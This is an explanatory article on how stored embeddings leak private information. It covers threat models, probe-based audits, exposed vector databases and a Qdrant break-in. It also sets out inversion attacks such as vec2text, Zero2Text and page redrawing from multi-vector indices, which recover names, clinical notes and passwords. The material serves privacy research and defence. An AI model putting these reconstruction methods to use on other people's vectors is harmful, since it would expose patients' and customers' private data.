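# Privacy leakage from embeddings

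## Embeddings, who holds them and how leakage is measured

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a machine-learning model computes from an input, such as a sentence, a photograph of a face, a few seconds of sound, a customer's purchases or a person's place in a social network. The model, called an encoder, learns to give similar inputs similar numbers. An embedding is also called a vector because its numbers are the coordinates of a point in space. Businesses store large numbers of vectors because they make it easy to find similar items, and many of those vectors describe people. Privacy leakage from embeddings is whatever someone who obtains the vectors, or only the distances between them, can learn about the people and objects they represent.

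Real vectors are long. The four sound encoders that Chhaglani (2026), in *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?*, examined produce between 512 and 2,048 numbers per clip. Three numbers are enough to show the idea. Suppose an encoder turns "She has type 2 diabetes" into (4, 3, 0), "He injects insulin daily" into (3, 4, 0) and "The ferry leaves at noon" into (0, 0, 5). The usual measure of likeness between two vectors a and b is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

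cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors position by position and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. For the two medical sentences, the numerator is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 + 0 × 0 = 24 and each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Each medical sentence has a similarity of 0 with the ferry sentence, because their vectors are perpendicular. Vectors that point the same way score 1 whatever their lengths. A search by cosine similarity for one medical sentence finds the other, which a keyword search would miss because the two have no words in common.

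Search engine operators encode every document once and store the embeddings in a vector database, which returns the ones closest to a query. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) describes how the encoder first turns a user's input into a query vector and the database then looks for its neighbours. Chatbots that answer from a company's own documents also pass the retrieved passages to a language model, which writes the reply. A hotel's chatbot, for instance, finds the stored sentence about opening hours and rephrases it for the guest. Recommenders commonly keep a vector for each user and each product and suggest the products whose vectors are closest to the user's. A face recognition system stores a vector, known as a template, for each enrolled person and accepts a new photograph if its vector is close enough to the template.

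### The belief that vectors are safe

In *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?*, an essay in The Gradient, the computer scientist Jack Morris imagines a software engineer building such a chatbot. A privacy policy covers the customer documents, but the text stays on the premises and only vectors go to the outside database. Because the vectors look like random numbers, the engineer concludes that nothing private has been shared. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that people often treat embeddings as anonymized, and Chhaglani describes the same assumption about devices that send sound vectors to the cloud instead of recordings.

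No one can read a vector by eye, and encoding a text can lose information about it. By the data processing inequality, computing a function of some data never adds information about where the data came from, so an encoder can at best preserve what was there. Some of its operations, such as setting every negative number to zero, discard information, but how much is lost overall is an open question. Morris considers a text of 32 tokens (word pieces, about 25 words in all) and a vector of 768 numbers at 32 bits each, or 24,576 bits in total. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the text needs only about 500 bits, so the vector could hold it roughly fifty times over. This capacity does not prove that the encoder preserves the text, but vec2text, a method that guesses a text and corrects the guess until its vector fits the original, recovers many short texts word for word.

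The encoder's purpose also makes leakage harder for the engineer to prevent. A search for diabetes can find a note about insulin only if the note's subject affects its embedding, and anyone who holds the embedding can try to infer the subject from it.

### What the attacker has and wants

How much private information an attacker can learn depends on what they have besides the vectors. Security researchers set this out in a threat model, a description of what the attacker has, can do and wants.

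The weakest attacker has only a table of vectors and doesn't know the name of the encoder that produced them. The distances between rows still show which records resemble each other, but recovering the text behind a row is much harder. Some owners try to keep attackers in this position by running a private encoder on their own machines. *Transform Before You Query* (2025) cites two 2025 methods, one by Jha and colleagues and one by Zhang and colleagues, that extract text even then.

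Many owners use a commercial or freely downloadable encoder, and an attacker who knows which one can use it too. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) treats access to both the vectors and the encoder as the standard assumption behind attacks that reconstruct text. An attacker who suspects that a record contains one of a thousand possible diagnoses can encode all thousand and check which resulting vector is closest to the record's. The attacker can also encode millions of public texts and use them to train a model that reconstructs text from vectors. A provider that runs both the encoder and the database already has this access without stealing anything.

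An attacker without access to the encoder may still have examples, such as a few leaked documents with their vectors, or the gender or diagnosis of some of the people in the table. *ALGEN* (2025) uses a few text-and-vector pairs to align the victim's vectors with those of an encoder the attacker controls. A single leaked pair is enough for a poor reconstruction, with a Rouge-L score of 10 on a scale where 100 means that the rebuilt text has the same words in the same order as the original.

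Search results can leak information even when the vectors are encrypted. In the setting of *More Than You Expect!* (2026), the records, vectors and queries all stay encrypted, and the search server sees only the identifiers of the records that each query returns. Records that are repeatedly returned together probably concern the same subject, so the server can infer hidden categories without decrypting anything. An attacker who sees the similarity scores can infer more, and can sometimes match encoded personal records to named people from the scores alone. Both are cases of relational leakage, in which the information comes from the relations between vectors rather than from any single vector.

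Attackers also have different goals. Embedding inversion reconstructs the input, or a close approximation of it. Attribute inference infers a single trait, such as gender, age or diagnosis, without reconstructing the rest. It can succeed on vectors that retain too little detail for inversion.

Re-identification by linking puts a name to an anonymous vector. IronCore Labs, a data-security vendor, describes how this works for faces. An intruder compares stolen face vectors with a private collection of vectors whose owners are known, and each match attaches a name to whatever else the stolen database held, such as medical data or buying habits. This requires no inversion, but both collections normally have to come from the same encoder, because two encoders of the same design trained from different random starting values produce different numbers for the same input.

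In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a given person's data was used to train a model. If the model was trained only on data from a heart clinic's patients, confirming this reveals that the person was a patient there.

### How an audit measures leakage

An auditor tests whether vectors reveal a trait by attempting the attack. The auditor collects vectors from people whose trait is known, trains a small classifier called a probe on some of them, and uses it to predict the trait from the rest. Chhaglani's probe is logistic regression, which multiplies each coordinate by a weight and classifies the vector by the sum. The encoder stays unchanged throughout.

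The score means little unless it is compared with chance, which is 0.50 for two equally likely answers and 0.20 for five. Plain accuracy is misleading when one answer is common. If 90 people in 100 are healthy, a probe that calls everyone healthy is right 90% of the time even though it has learned nothing. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies within each class. In this example they are 100% for the healthy and 0% for the sick, so the probe's balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as chance.

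A probe's score also depends on whether the same people appear in its training and test data. Two recordings of one person resemble each other for many reasons, so a probe trained on that person can recognise the voice and return the label that went with it. Chhaglani's gender test has this weakness. It uses 100 clips from five speakers and splits them by clip, so the same speakers can appear in both sets. A probe that had only learned to tell the five voices apart could score perfectly on gender. Chhaglani acknowledges this and limits the gender result to the speakers tested. An identity audit needs the same people in both sets, because the attacker has to have heard a person before to identify them, but the test recordings must be new.

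Information theory turns a probe's score into a quantity of leakage. Write S for the sensitive trait and Z for the vector. The mutual information between them is

I(Z;S) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

H(S) is the attacker's uncertainty about the trait before seeing the vector, and H(S|Z) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. H(S) is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over the trait's possible values, where p is the probability of each value. A trait that splits the population in half has an uncertainty of 1 bit.

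If a probe guesses such a trait with 90% accuracy in both classes, then once the guess is known, the trait matches it with probability 0.9 and differs with probability 0.1. The remaining uncertainty is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), or about 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits, so the guess removes 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The probe computed its guess from the vector, so by the data processing inequality the guess cannot hold more information about the trait than the vector does. The vector therefore leaks at least 0.53 bits, and a better probe might show that it leaks more.

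For an evenly split trait, 60% accuracy in both classes guarantees only 0.03 bits of information about the trait, 75% guarantees 0.19 and 99% guarantees 0.92. If only one person in ten has the trait, the total uncertainty is 0.47 bits, and a probe that is right 90% of the time in both classes removes 0.21 bits of it. Half the people this probe flags do not have the trait. A balanced accuracy of 0.90 can therefore indicate a serious leak about a population but still be weak evidence about any one member.

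The bound depends on the probe's true accuracy, which a small test estimates imprecisely. A probe that gets 18 out of 20 right has an observed accuracy of 90%, but its true accuracy could be just under 70%, which would reduce the guaranteed leak to about 0.12 bits.

Chhaglani adds a measurement that needs no probe. A second encoder, built to tell speakers apart, processes the same clips. Chhaglani reduces each set of vectors to ten components, finds the combinations in one set that correlate best with combinations in the other, and estimates the mutual information across five such pairs. Because this search finds some agreement even in noise, Chhaglani repeats it 100 times with the pairing of the vectors shuffled, as a baseline. The result indicates how much the sound vectors overlap with speaker identity, but Chhaglani does not present it as an estimate of I(Z;S) itself.

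### Why a failed probe proves little

A probe that scores at chance shows only that this probe, with this much training data, found no leak. Suppose each vector has two coordinates, each either +1 or −1, with equal numbers of people at the four combinations, and a person has the trait exactly when the two signs agree. The vector then determines the trait completely, which is a leak of one full bit. Yet neither coordinate is correlated with the trait, nor is any weighted sum of them. Logistic regression does best by giving both coordinates zero weight, which leaves it guessing, while a probe that multiplies the coordinates together is right every time. An auditor who tried only logistic regression would report no leak, even though an attacker with a slightly better probe could recover everyone's trait. More training data can also reveal a leak that a probe had missed.

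It therefore helps to distinguish between information that some classifier can recover and information that lies along a single direction. Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, call the second kind structured leakage. An embedding has structured leakage at level r if people's positions along some direction in the space correlate with the trait at r or more. The example with the signs has no such direction, though a classifier can fully recover the trait.

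If such a direction exists, an attacker who knows it can sort people by their position along it. Bingham and colleagues prove that the average positions of people with and without the trait differ by rσ/√(p(1 − p)), where r is the correlation between position and trait, σ is the standard deviation of the positions, and p is the share of people with the trait. For an even split and a correlation of 0.8, the difference is 1.6 standard deviations. Any ordinary use of the vectors that follows this direction, such as sorting customers into segments, will divide people by the trait even if nobody intended it.

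An embedding can reveal a trait that was left out of the input. Bingham and colleagues gave a self-organizing map the answers to 22 questions on ethics and morals from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, but withheld the respondents' ages. A self-organizing map spreads a grid of reference points over the data and assigns each person to the nearest one. Among the Canadian respondents, no single answer correlated with age more strongly than 0.35. The embedding combined many of these weak correlations, and one of its coordinates, the distance from a person to the assigned reference point, had a rank correlation of 0.85 with age.

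This result shows that a withheld trait can become the main axis of an embedding, but not that it usually does. On the same survey and on US census records, the authors also tried five more common ways of condensing data. They searched each for the direction that correlated best with the trait and found no correlation above 0.44.

### Incidents outside research

As of 6 December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly documented a case outside research in which someone stole embeddings and then inverted them, or used them to infer traits or identify people. Vector databases do leak, but the known leaks suggest that thieves seldom need the embeddings, which may be one reason no such case has been documented. Legit Security's *The Risks Lurking in Publicly Exposed GenAI Development Services* explains that these databases keep human-readable text next to each embedding because the application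 has to show or use what it finds.

Orca Security, a cloud-security company, found databases on several platforms that anyone on the internet could open without a password. They held names, national ID numbers, diagnoses, photographs of patients and face recognition records tied to employee profiles. One contained support tickets in which customers had included their passwords, and Orca's researchers used these passwords to log in to accounts on other services. Orca sells a tool for detecting such exposures and doesn't say how many databases it found, so its report is more useful for learning what kinds of data leak than for estimating how often leaks happen.

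In April 2025, another security firm, UpGuard (2025), surveyed 1,170 internet-facing databases running Chroma, a popular open-source product that requires no login by default. Of these, 406 returned data to an anonymous visitor. Most held little beyond experiments, but one exposed personal information from Canva Creators, a programme of the design company Canva. Requiring a login is not always enough to protect a server. ThaiCERT's *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* (2026) relays a finding by the security company HiddenLayer that outsiders could run their own code on vulnerable Chroma servers without logging in.

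Thieves can often get the original data from systems other than vector databases too, so they don't need to reconstruct it from embeddings. In August 2026, a misconfigured database at the face-search service ClarityCheck exposed more than nine million images, according to TechRadar's *Over 9 million facial recognition images leaked in major breach*.

The absence of known cases is also weak evidence that nobody has tried. An attacker who has copied a set of vectors can invert and link them on their own computer, so the victim has no logs of either step.

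In the closest known incident, intruders used stolen credentials to gain administrative access to part of the cloud service of Qdrant, a German vector database company (Antipov, 2026, *Qdrant взломана. Хакеры захватили административный доступ к облаку*, in Russian). They got in at the end of November 2026, and Qdrant noticed suspicious activity on 3 December. By then the intruders had obtained further credentials for the systems that run customers' databases. They could also read the directory of users, and because Qdrant did not log such reads, it cannot rule out that they copied names and email addresses. On 6 December Qdrant's *Security maintenance* (2026) announced urgent work on its clusters in one region, without linking it to the break-in. Qdrant is still investigating and has not established whether the intruders took anything from the customers' databases.

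## Text reconstructed from a single vector

A vector of 768 numbers still has far more room than a short text needs if the database stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32. The vector then holds 12,288 bits, while a text of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 480. The encoder has to give some texts the same vector only beyond about 820 tokens, when possible texts outnumber possible vectors. Ordinary sentences need even fewer bits, because most strings of tokens are gibberish that nobody would write.

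A vector with enough capacity to store a text still reveals nothing about it if the encoder gives every text the same vector. Even when the encoder gives different texts different vectors, an attacker cannot encode and compare every candidate, because there are about 10¹⁴⁴ possible texts of 32 tokens. Attackers therefore train a model to guess the text from the vector, or search for it in small steps.

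### From lists of words to sentences

In 2020 Congzheng Song and Ananth Raghunathan recovered words from sentence embeddings. Their attacker encodes many public sentences and trains a network to predict, from a vector alone, which words the sentence contains. Li, Xu and Song (2023) point out in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* that the resulting unordered set of words does not distinguish "Alice likes Bob" from "Bob likes Alice".

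Li and colleagues also found that the recovered words were mostly useless. They ran two versions of the word-set attack against five encoders, on chat messages and on sentences from Wikipedia questions. Both versions returned mainly words like "the", "to" and "my", and both recovered less than 3% of the named entities, such as names of people, places and organisations.

A generative inversion attack uses GPT-2, a small language model, to reconstruct a sentence from its vector. The model receives the vector in the position where the first word would normally go, and is trained to generate the original sentence, predicting each word from the vector and the words already written. On chat messages averaging 12 words, the attack recovered between 28% and 56% of the named entities, depending on the encoder. On Wikipedia sentences, it recovered 15% to 18%. For a question about the population of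 Fresno in 2010, most attempts produced a question about the population of "the city", and seven out of ten missed the name Fresno.

A language model can guess common phrases without the vector, so Li and colleagues tested how much an attacker could recover that way. They tuned another GPT-2 on the same chats and gave it the first word of each message and the whole conversation before it. Its guesses contained 23% of the original words, while the reconstructions from vectors contained 60% to 72%, so most of what the attack recovered came from the vector. The attack's training sentences came from the same two collections as the test sentences, an advantage that a real attacker may lack.

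### Wording, gist and sensitive detail

The word-set attacks could get a respectable share of the words right while revealing almost nothing private. The reverse also happens. Suppose the original text is "Anna Weber tested positive for HIV in March", and two attacks return these reconstructions:

- "Anna Weber tested negative for HIV in March"
- "HIV infection was confirmed for Anna Weber"

Token F1, a common score, combines the share of the original's words that the reconstruction contains with the share of the reconstruction's words that are correct. If each whole word counts as a token, the "tested negative" reconstruction scores 0.88 because seven of its eight words are right, but it gets the diagnosis wrong. The "infection was confirmed" reconstruction reveals the diagnosis but scores only 0.53, because it shares just four words with the original. Both reconstructions score zero on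 exact match, the share of texts that an attack reproduces perfectly.

Researchers use several other scores. BLEU counts runs of consecutive words that also occur in the original, so it is stricter than token F1 about word order. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the words in context and gives credit for synonyms, so it measures gist. Neither gives extra weight to the one word that matters to Anna Weber. To measure whether such sensitive details were recovered, an evaluator has to count names, diagnoses or numbers separately, as Li and colleagues did with named entities, or have a person or a language model judge what each reconstruction reveals.

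### How vec2text works

Vec2text was the first attack to recover many short texts word for word. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, treat inversion as a search for the text whose own vector comes closest to the stolen one:

x̂ = argmax cos(φ(x), e)

Here e is the stolen vector, φ is the encoder, and x ranges over all possible texts. The attacker must be able to run the encoder on texts they choose, but doesn't need to know how it works inside.

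The attacker begins by encoding a large collection of public text. For GTR-base, a freely downloadable encoder built for search, Morris and colleagues used 5 million Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens. They calculate that encoding 5 million documents of 70 tokens with OpenAI's commercial encoder would have cost $35 at its 2023 price.

The attacker trains a language model, called the inverter, on these pairs of texts and vectors. A small network converts the vector into 16 word-like inputs, and the inverter writes a text from them. This first guess usually has the right subject and many of the right words. On GTR-base, the first guesses had a token F1 of 67 out of 100, and none matched the original text exactly.

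The attacker then encodes the guess with the same encoder to get its vector, ê. The difference from the target, e − ê, shows how far off the guess is and in which direction. In the earlier three-number example, if the stolen vector for "She has type 2 diabetes" is (4, 3, 0) and the vector for the guess "He injects insulin daily" is (3, 4, 0), the difference is (1, −1, 0).

A second language model, the corrector, takes the target vector, the guess's vector, the difference between the two and the text of the guess, and writes a new text. Morris and colleagues trained it on the inverter's mistakes, so it learned which changes of wording go with which differences. Although it corrected each guess only once in training, an attacker runs it repeatedly, encoding each new text before the next correction.

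The strongest version of the attack also uses beam search, which follows several guesses at once. If the attacker keeps eight guesses, each gets eight possible corrections, and the eight of these 64 texts with vectors closest to the target go on to the next round.

Morris and colleagues show the process on a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name but gave the birth as 11 August 1974 in Erlangen, and its cosine similarity to the target was 0.85. The second corrected the year but put the birth on 18 August in "Egeland". The third lacked only a comma, which the fourth supplied. The second and third guesses both had a similarity of 0.99, so an attacker can't be sure the details are right when the similarity is just short of 1. But Morris and colleagues found no sign of different texts sharing a vector,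 so a reconstruction with a similarity of exactly 1 is almost certainly perfect. An attacker can therefore often identify perfect reconstructions without seeing the originals.

### What vec2text recovered in 2023

On Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens encoded with GTR-base, the full method recovered 92% exactly. Without beam search, 50 rounds of correction recovered 41%.

Most of this success depends on encoding each guess. In a separate test without beam search, Morris and colleagues trained one corrector that received the guess's vector and another that received only its text. After 50 rounds, the first had 52% of the passages exactly right and the second had 4%. The initial guess hardly mattered, since 20 rounds of correction still recovered about half of the passages when they replaced the inverter's guess with random tokens or an unrelated sentence. The information evidently comes from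 the target vector and the repeated comparisons with it.

Longer texts were much harder to reconstruct. For text-embedding-ada-002, then a leading commercial encoder from OpenAI, vec2text exactly recovered 61% of web passages of about 32 tokens but only 8% of those of about 81 tokens. The longer reconstructions still had a token F1 of 84, so they would be nearly as useful to an intruder who only wanted to know a document's subject. Token F1 fell to 52 on news articles cut to 128 tokens, which were unlike the text used to train the attack. Morris and colleagues did not test longer texts, although many encoders accept thousands of tokens and businesses commonly encode long passages.

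Morris and colleagues ran their most sensitive test on MIMIC-III, a research database of clinical notes from critical care. They selected notes that contained a name and cut them to 32 tokens. The names were fake ones that other researchers had inserted after the real ones were removed, so the hospital's patients were not at risk. An attack trained on Wikipedia recovered 94% of the first names, 95% of the last names and 89% of the full names, but only 26% of the notes exactly. Without corrections, the inverter recovered 11% of the full names. Because the inserted names were unrelated to the medical content, the attack must have recovered them from the vectors.

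The reconstructions recovered medical content less evenly. They were best at recovering general words such as "arrived" and "transferred", and worst at specific terms such as "hypoxic". In one note about an infant on a breathing tube, the reconstruction kept the medical situation and the first name but changed the surname Arntson to "Arpson". Anyone searching for the family would have a slightly wrong surname, but the reconstruction would still be enough to confirm the patient's identity for someone who already suspected it.

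### A replication, and what happens with passwords

Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the main experiments with the original team's released model weights. They recovered 94% of the 32-token passages from GTR-base, compared with 92% originally, and 8.1% of the 81-token passages from OpenAI's encoder, compared with 8.0%. They did not train new inverters, so their results confirm the measurements but do not test the training.

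Seputis and Langerak could not reproduce one result from the 2023 paper. With OpenAI's encoder and 32-token passages, they recovered 4.8% of the passages exactly, compared with the 61% reported in the paper. The original team had used an inverter trained on texts of up to 32 tokens but never released it, so Seputis and Langerak had to use the one trained on texts of up to 128 tokens. They then tested both released inverters on texts of many lengths and found that each worked best at the length it was trained for.

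An attacker who doesn't know how long the hidden texts are can still train inverters for several lengths, run all of them on each vector, and keep the reconstruction whose own vector is closest to the original. A low score from one inverter is therefore poor evidence that a collection is safe.

The replication often scored below the original on unfamiliar kinds of text. Its BLEU score was 9 instead of 23 on a set of biomedical articles, but 95 on short questions from the website Quora, almost the same as in the original. Seputis and Langerak suspect that the original team used inverters with more training for some of these tests, and they note that some of the original team's samples contained only 90 texts.

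Seputis and Langerak also tested vec2text on passwords, which have little meaning for an encoder to capture. They took 1,000 easy, 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard passwords from a leak at the web host 000Webhost and encoded each one separately. Using embeddings from OpenAI's encoder, vec2text recovered 36% of the easy passwords, such as "mafia4", 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. It recovered none from GTR-base embeddings. Seputis and Langerak don't know why, but they suggest that the inverter for GTR-base may have done worse because it was trained on less data.

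An attacker would hardly need vec2text to recover weak passwords, since anyone who can run the encoder can encode a published list of common passwords and look for an identical vector. The results for hard passwords are more worrying because long strings of random characters are not on such lists. But a password in a real database is usually part of a longer message, like the support tickets that Orca Security found, and the experiment did not test how well vec2text recovers passwords from such messages.

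Seputis and Langerak also confirmed that adding noise to the vectors or rounding their coordinates more coarsely weakens vec2text, at least when the attacker has not trained on vectors altered in the same way.

### Commercial encoders in 2026

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted vec2text to OpenAI's newer text-embedding-3-small encoder and to Mistral's mistral-embed, and included GTR-base for comparison. They trained an inverter and a corrector for each encoder on about 8.8 million web passages. Training for the OpenAI encoder took about two and a half days on five graphics processors. After training, the attack took about four seconds per vector.

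The test covered five categories of text with 800 samples each, all between 60 and 80 characters long. The health-related category consisted of questions and requests that people might type into a chatbot, selected by keywords such as "symptom" and "doctor". The attack used at most five rounds of correction and no beam search. A reconstruction counted as exact if it matched the original apart from capitalization and surrounding spaces.

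| Category | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The attack recovered nearly half of the health-related instructions exactly from the OpenAI encoder's vectors. With 800 samples, the sampling error is about 3.5 percentage points either way, too small to explain the gap between 47.4% and 31.6%. Chance in training might explain some of it, because Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack from a single random seed, and another run could produce a better or worse inverter. Their ranking of the encoders is therefore provisional and doesn't justify choosing mistral-embed for its privacy.

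The health figure may reflect predictable wording rather than any unusual exposure of medical text. Many health questions follow a pattern like "What are the symptoms of…", so an inverter that has learned the pattern has to recover only the name of the disease from the vector. A paraphrase test weakly supports this explanation. Elaasar and Lopes had a language model reword each general instruction without changing its meaning, and exact matches fell for all three encoders. They did not test how well the inverter would do with no vector, or with the wrong one, so their results don't show how much of each success came from guessing.

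The attack was fairly weak, and a more patient attacker could probably do better on these texts. In the 2023 experiments, adding beam search more than doubled exact recovery from GTR-base. The inverters had also trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, while the test texts were perhaps 15 or 20 tokens long, and the replication suggests that this kind of mismatch can greatly reduce accuracy.

BERTScore was at least 87 out of 100 for every kind of prose and every encoder, and it reached 98 for health-related instructions from the OpenAI encoder. The gist was therefore usually close even where the words differed. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure whether the sensitive details survived. Some of their examples fall outside the length range of the test, so they show what kinds of error occur but not how often. In one of these, a question about the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults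 came back as a question about the disease's symptoms and treatment, with no mention of adults or early signs.

### Attacks that skip the training

Vec2text requires a new inverter and corrector for every encoder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) removes this requirement with a method called ZSinvert. A language model proposes pieces of text, the attacker encodes them, and the search continues from those whose vectors are closest to the target. The same tools work on any encoder the attacker can query. A private encoder is exposed to this attack only if outsiders can get it to encode texts they choose.

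ZSinvert recovers exact wording less well than vec2text, with a token F1 of about 50 to 60, compared with vec2text's 99 on short passages. Yet when Zhang and colleagues applied it to emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron and had GPT-4 compare the results with the originals, GPT-4 labeled 82% to 92% of the reconstructions as leaking some information. Most of those reconstructions had few words in common with the emails. Leaking "some information" is a weak criterion, and a reconstruction that meets it may reveal only the topic of a message.

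Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, also do without training in advance and try to send fewer texts to the victim's encoder. Their attacker runs a second, freely available encoder at home and learns during the attack how its vectors correspond to the victim's. The text grows one token at a time:

1. A language model proposes up to 1,000 continuations, and the home encoder turns each into a vector.
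2. The attacker converts these vectors into estimates of what the victim's encoder would have produced, and sends only the most promising texts to the real encoder.
3. The true vectors that come back improve the conversion.
4. The attacker scores all the continuations again, by how natural they are as language and how close their estimated vectors lie to the target, and keeps the best ten.

The conversion is a matrix W. After each round the attacker chooses the W that minimises

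Σ‖eᵢW − ẽᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖²

where eᵢ is the home encoder's vector for a text and ẽᵢ is the victim encoder's vector for the same text. The first term makes the estimates fit the true vectors collected so far. The second keeps the entries of W small, so that the conversion doesn't fit the few available examples too closely and fail on the next one. Early estimates are poor, so the attack gives closeness to the target more weight as the conversion improves.

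An attack on one vector takes about 2,180 queries totaling about 13,900 tokens, which cost about 0.14 cents at the 2023 price that Morris and colleagues quote. An intruder with a million vectors would pay around $1,400 but would have to send about two billion queries, which a provider might well notice or block.

On web passages encoded with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, Zero2Text scored 16 out of 100 on BLEU-2, a version of BLEU based on single words and word pairs. Kim and colleagues report that this is 6.4 times the score of vec2text, but they trained vec2text on only 1,000 pairs, while the original had millions. Zero2Text is therefore the better choice for an attacker who can't collect much data, but the comparison doesn't measure what vec2text can do after full training. ALGEN, the alignment method mentioned earlier, was given the same 1,000 pairs and scored 15 on Rouge-L, against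 26 for Zero2Text. Those pairs came from a different kind of text than the test passages, and an alignment learned in advance works poorly in that case.

In one example, Zero2Text reconstructs a passage about BACnet, a communication protocol for heating, ventilation and other building systems. The reconstruction contains the protocol's name and the correct information that devices in building automation use it to communicate. It also contains a claim that is not in the passage, that BACnet is the most widely used protocol in the industry. An attacker cannot easily tell the recovered facts from the invented ones.

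Kim and colleagues used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Using either a larger model or a better home encoder improved the results without extra training. Such attacks are likely to get stronger as freely available models improve.

### Reconstruction without queries during the attack

An attacker working on stolen vectors may want to avoid querying the encoder, because the provider may limit or notice the queries. The method in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* needs the encoder only beforehand, to produce training vectors for 2 million texts. The attacker can then reconstruct text from the stolen vectors offline.

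The model starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes, predicting the tokens at all positions together. In some versions, it erases its lowest-confidence predictions and tries them again. The stolen vector adjusts the calculations in every layer of the network. Eight passes are enough for a text of 32 tokens, whereas vec2text often needs more than 20 rounds of correction, each with a query.

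The web page for *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* lists 81.3% token accuracy among its key results, but the paper says this figure comes from the training data and may not hold for new texts. The best version of the method reproduced 13.1% of texts exactly. A language model that wrote fluent text without the vector got 2.1% of tokens right, so the vector contributes a great deal to the method's accuracy.

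The paper attributes the gap between the model and vec2text mainly to missing feedback, because the model never checks whether its text would produce the stolen vector. The 2023 experiment also suggests that feedback matters, since exact recovery fell from 52% to 4% when vec2text's corrector lost access to the guess's vector.

All of these methods depend on the victim's encoder at some stage. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares reconstruction attacks by what the attacker needs and concludes that every attack it covers requires either access to the encoder or leaked texts paired with their vectors. An attacker with neither may still be able to translate the vectors into the embedding space of an encoder they know and reconstruct the text from there.

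The need to query the victim's encoder during an attack may also be temporary. Morris and colleagues suggest training an imitation of the encoder and checking guesses against that, and the diffusion paper proposes much the same for its own method. If the imitation were accurate enough, an attacker could work offline and in private and still get the feedback that makes vec2text precise.

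## Page images and photographs read from stored vectors

Vec2text did worse on longer passages, where it had to recover more text from a single vector. Some newer search systems store about a thousand vectors for each page of a document, which gives an attacker far more information about the page.

To build an ordinary text index, software reads the words off each page, works out the layout and cuts the text into passages, and an encoder turns each passage into one vector. *ColPali* (2024) reports an average of 2.1 passages per page. It introduces an encoder, also called ColPali, that skips these steps and works from an image of the page. The encoder divides the image into a grid of 32 by 32 small squares, called patches, and computes a vector of 128 numbers for each patch, which makes 1,024 vectors per page. The index stores them in order from left to right and top to bottom.

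A search also turns the query into several vectors, roughly one per word, and scores a page by

score(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

where the qᵢ are the query's vectors and the dⱼ are the page's. Each query word finds the patch that fits it best, and the score adds up these best matches. The patches can be in any order without changing the score.

### What the attacker works out first

*Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, October 2026) showed how to redraw a page from such an index. The main target was Tomoro-ColQwen3-8B, a public encoder that turns each 32 × 32 pixel patch into a vector of 320 numbers. The test pages averaged 1,241 vectors, or about 397,000 numbers, compared with 768 numbers in a typical text vector.

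The attacker has the stored vectors and can run public encoders, but doesn't know which encoder produced the index. Liu and colleagues tried 13 candidate encoders. The attacker rules out those that produce vectors of the wrong length or could not have produced that many vectors per page, which leaves about three. The attacker then encodes 2,000 public pages with each remaining candidate and looks for close matches to the stored vectors. Encoders use different coordinate systems, so only the right one produces close matches. The method picked the right encoder in all 26,000 trials, each based on a single page. Liu and colleagues did not attack indices made with private encoders.

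The attacker also has to find the shape of the page. An index of 1,200 vectors could be 40 rows of 30 or 30 rows of 40. For each possible row width, the attacker compares every vector with the one that many places later. At the true width, each pair comes from patches directly above and below each other, which tend to look alike, so the average similarity is highest. This method found the right shape for 99.2% of the pages.

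### How the attack draws a page

The attacker trains an image generator on 682,818 public pages and their vectors. It works on a compressed version of each image, which a ready-made model can turn back into pixels. In training, the attacker mixes a compressed page x₀ with random noise x₁:

xₜ = t·x₀ + (1 − t)·x₁

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the page. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the page's vectors, and learns to predict x₀ − x₁, the direction from the noise to the page. To redraw an unknown page, the attacker starts from noise and takes 50 small steps in the predicted direction.

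Predicting the whole page in one step would give a worse picture, because if the vectors don't show clearly whether a digit is a 3 or an 8, the prediction with the smallest average error is a blur of both. Generating the page in steps lets the network produce one digit or the other, which is legible but may be wrong.

At every step, the network makes one prediction with the vectors and one without them, and the attacker multiplies the difference by four to give the vectors more influence. This raised the share of recovered words from 31% to 48% on a small set of trial pages. Training the generator took about 23 hours on one graphics processor.

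### How much of a page comes back

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on 2,000 pages from eight professional fields, including pharmaceuticals, finance and human resources. They ran text-recognition software on the original and redrawn pages and counted the words that reappeared. They also counted sensitive tokens, which they defined as numbers, capitalised words and acronyms. This definition covers names and dates, but also ordinary words at the start of a sentence.

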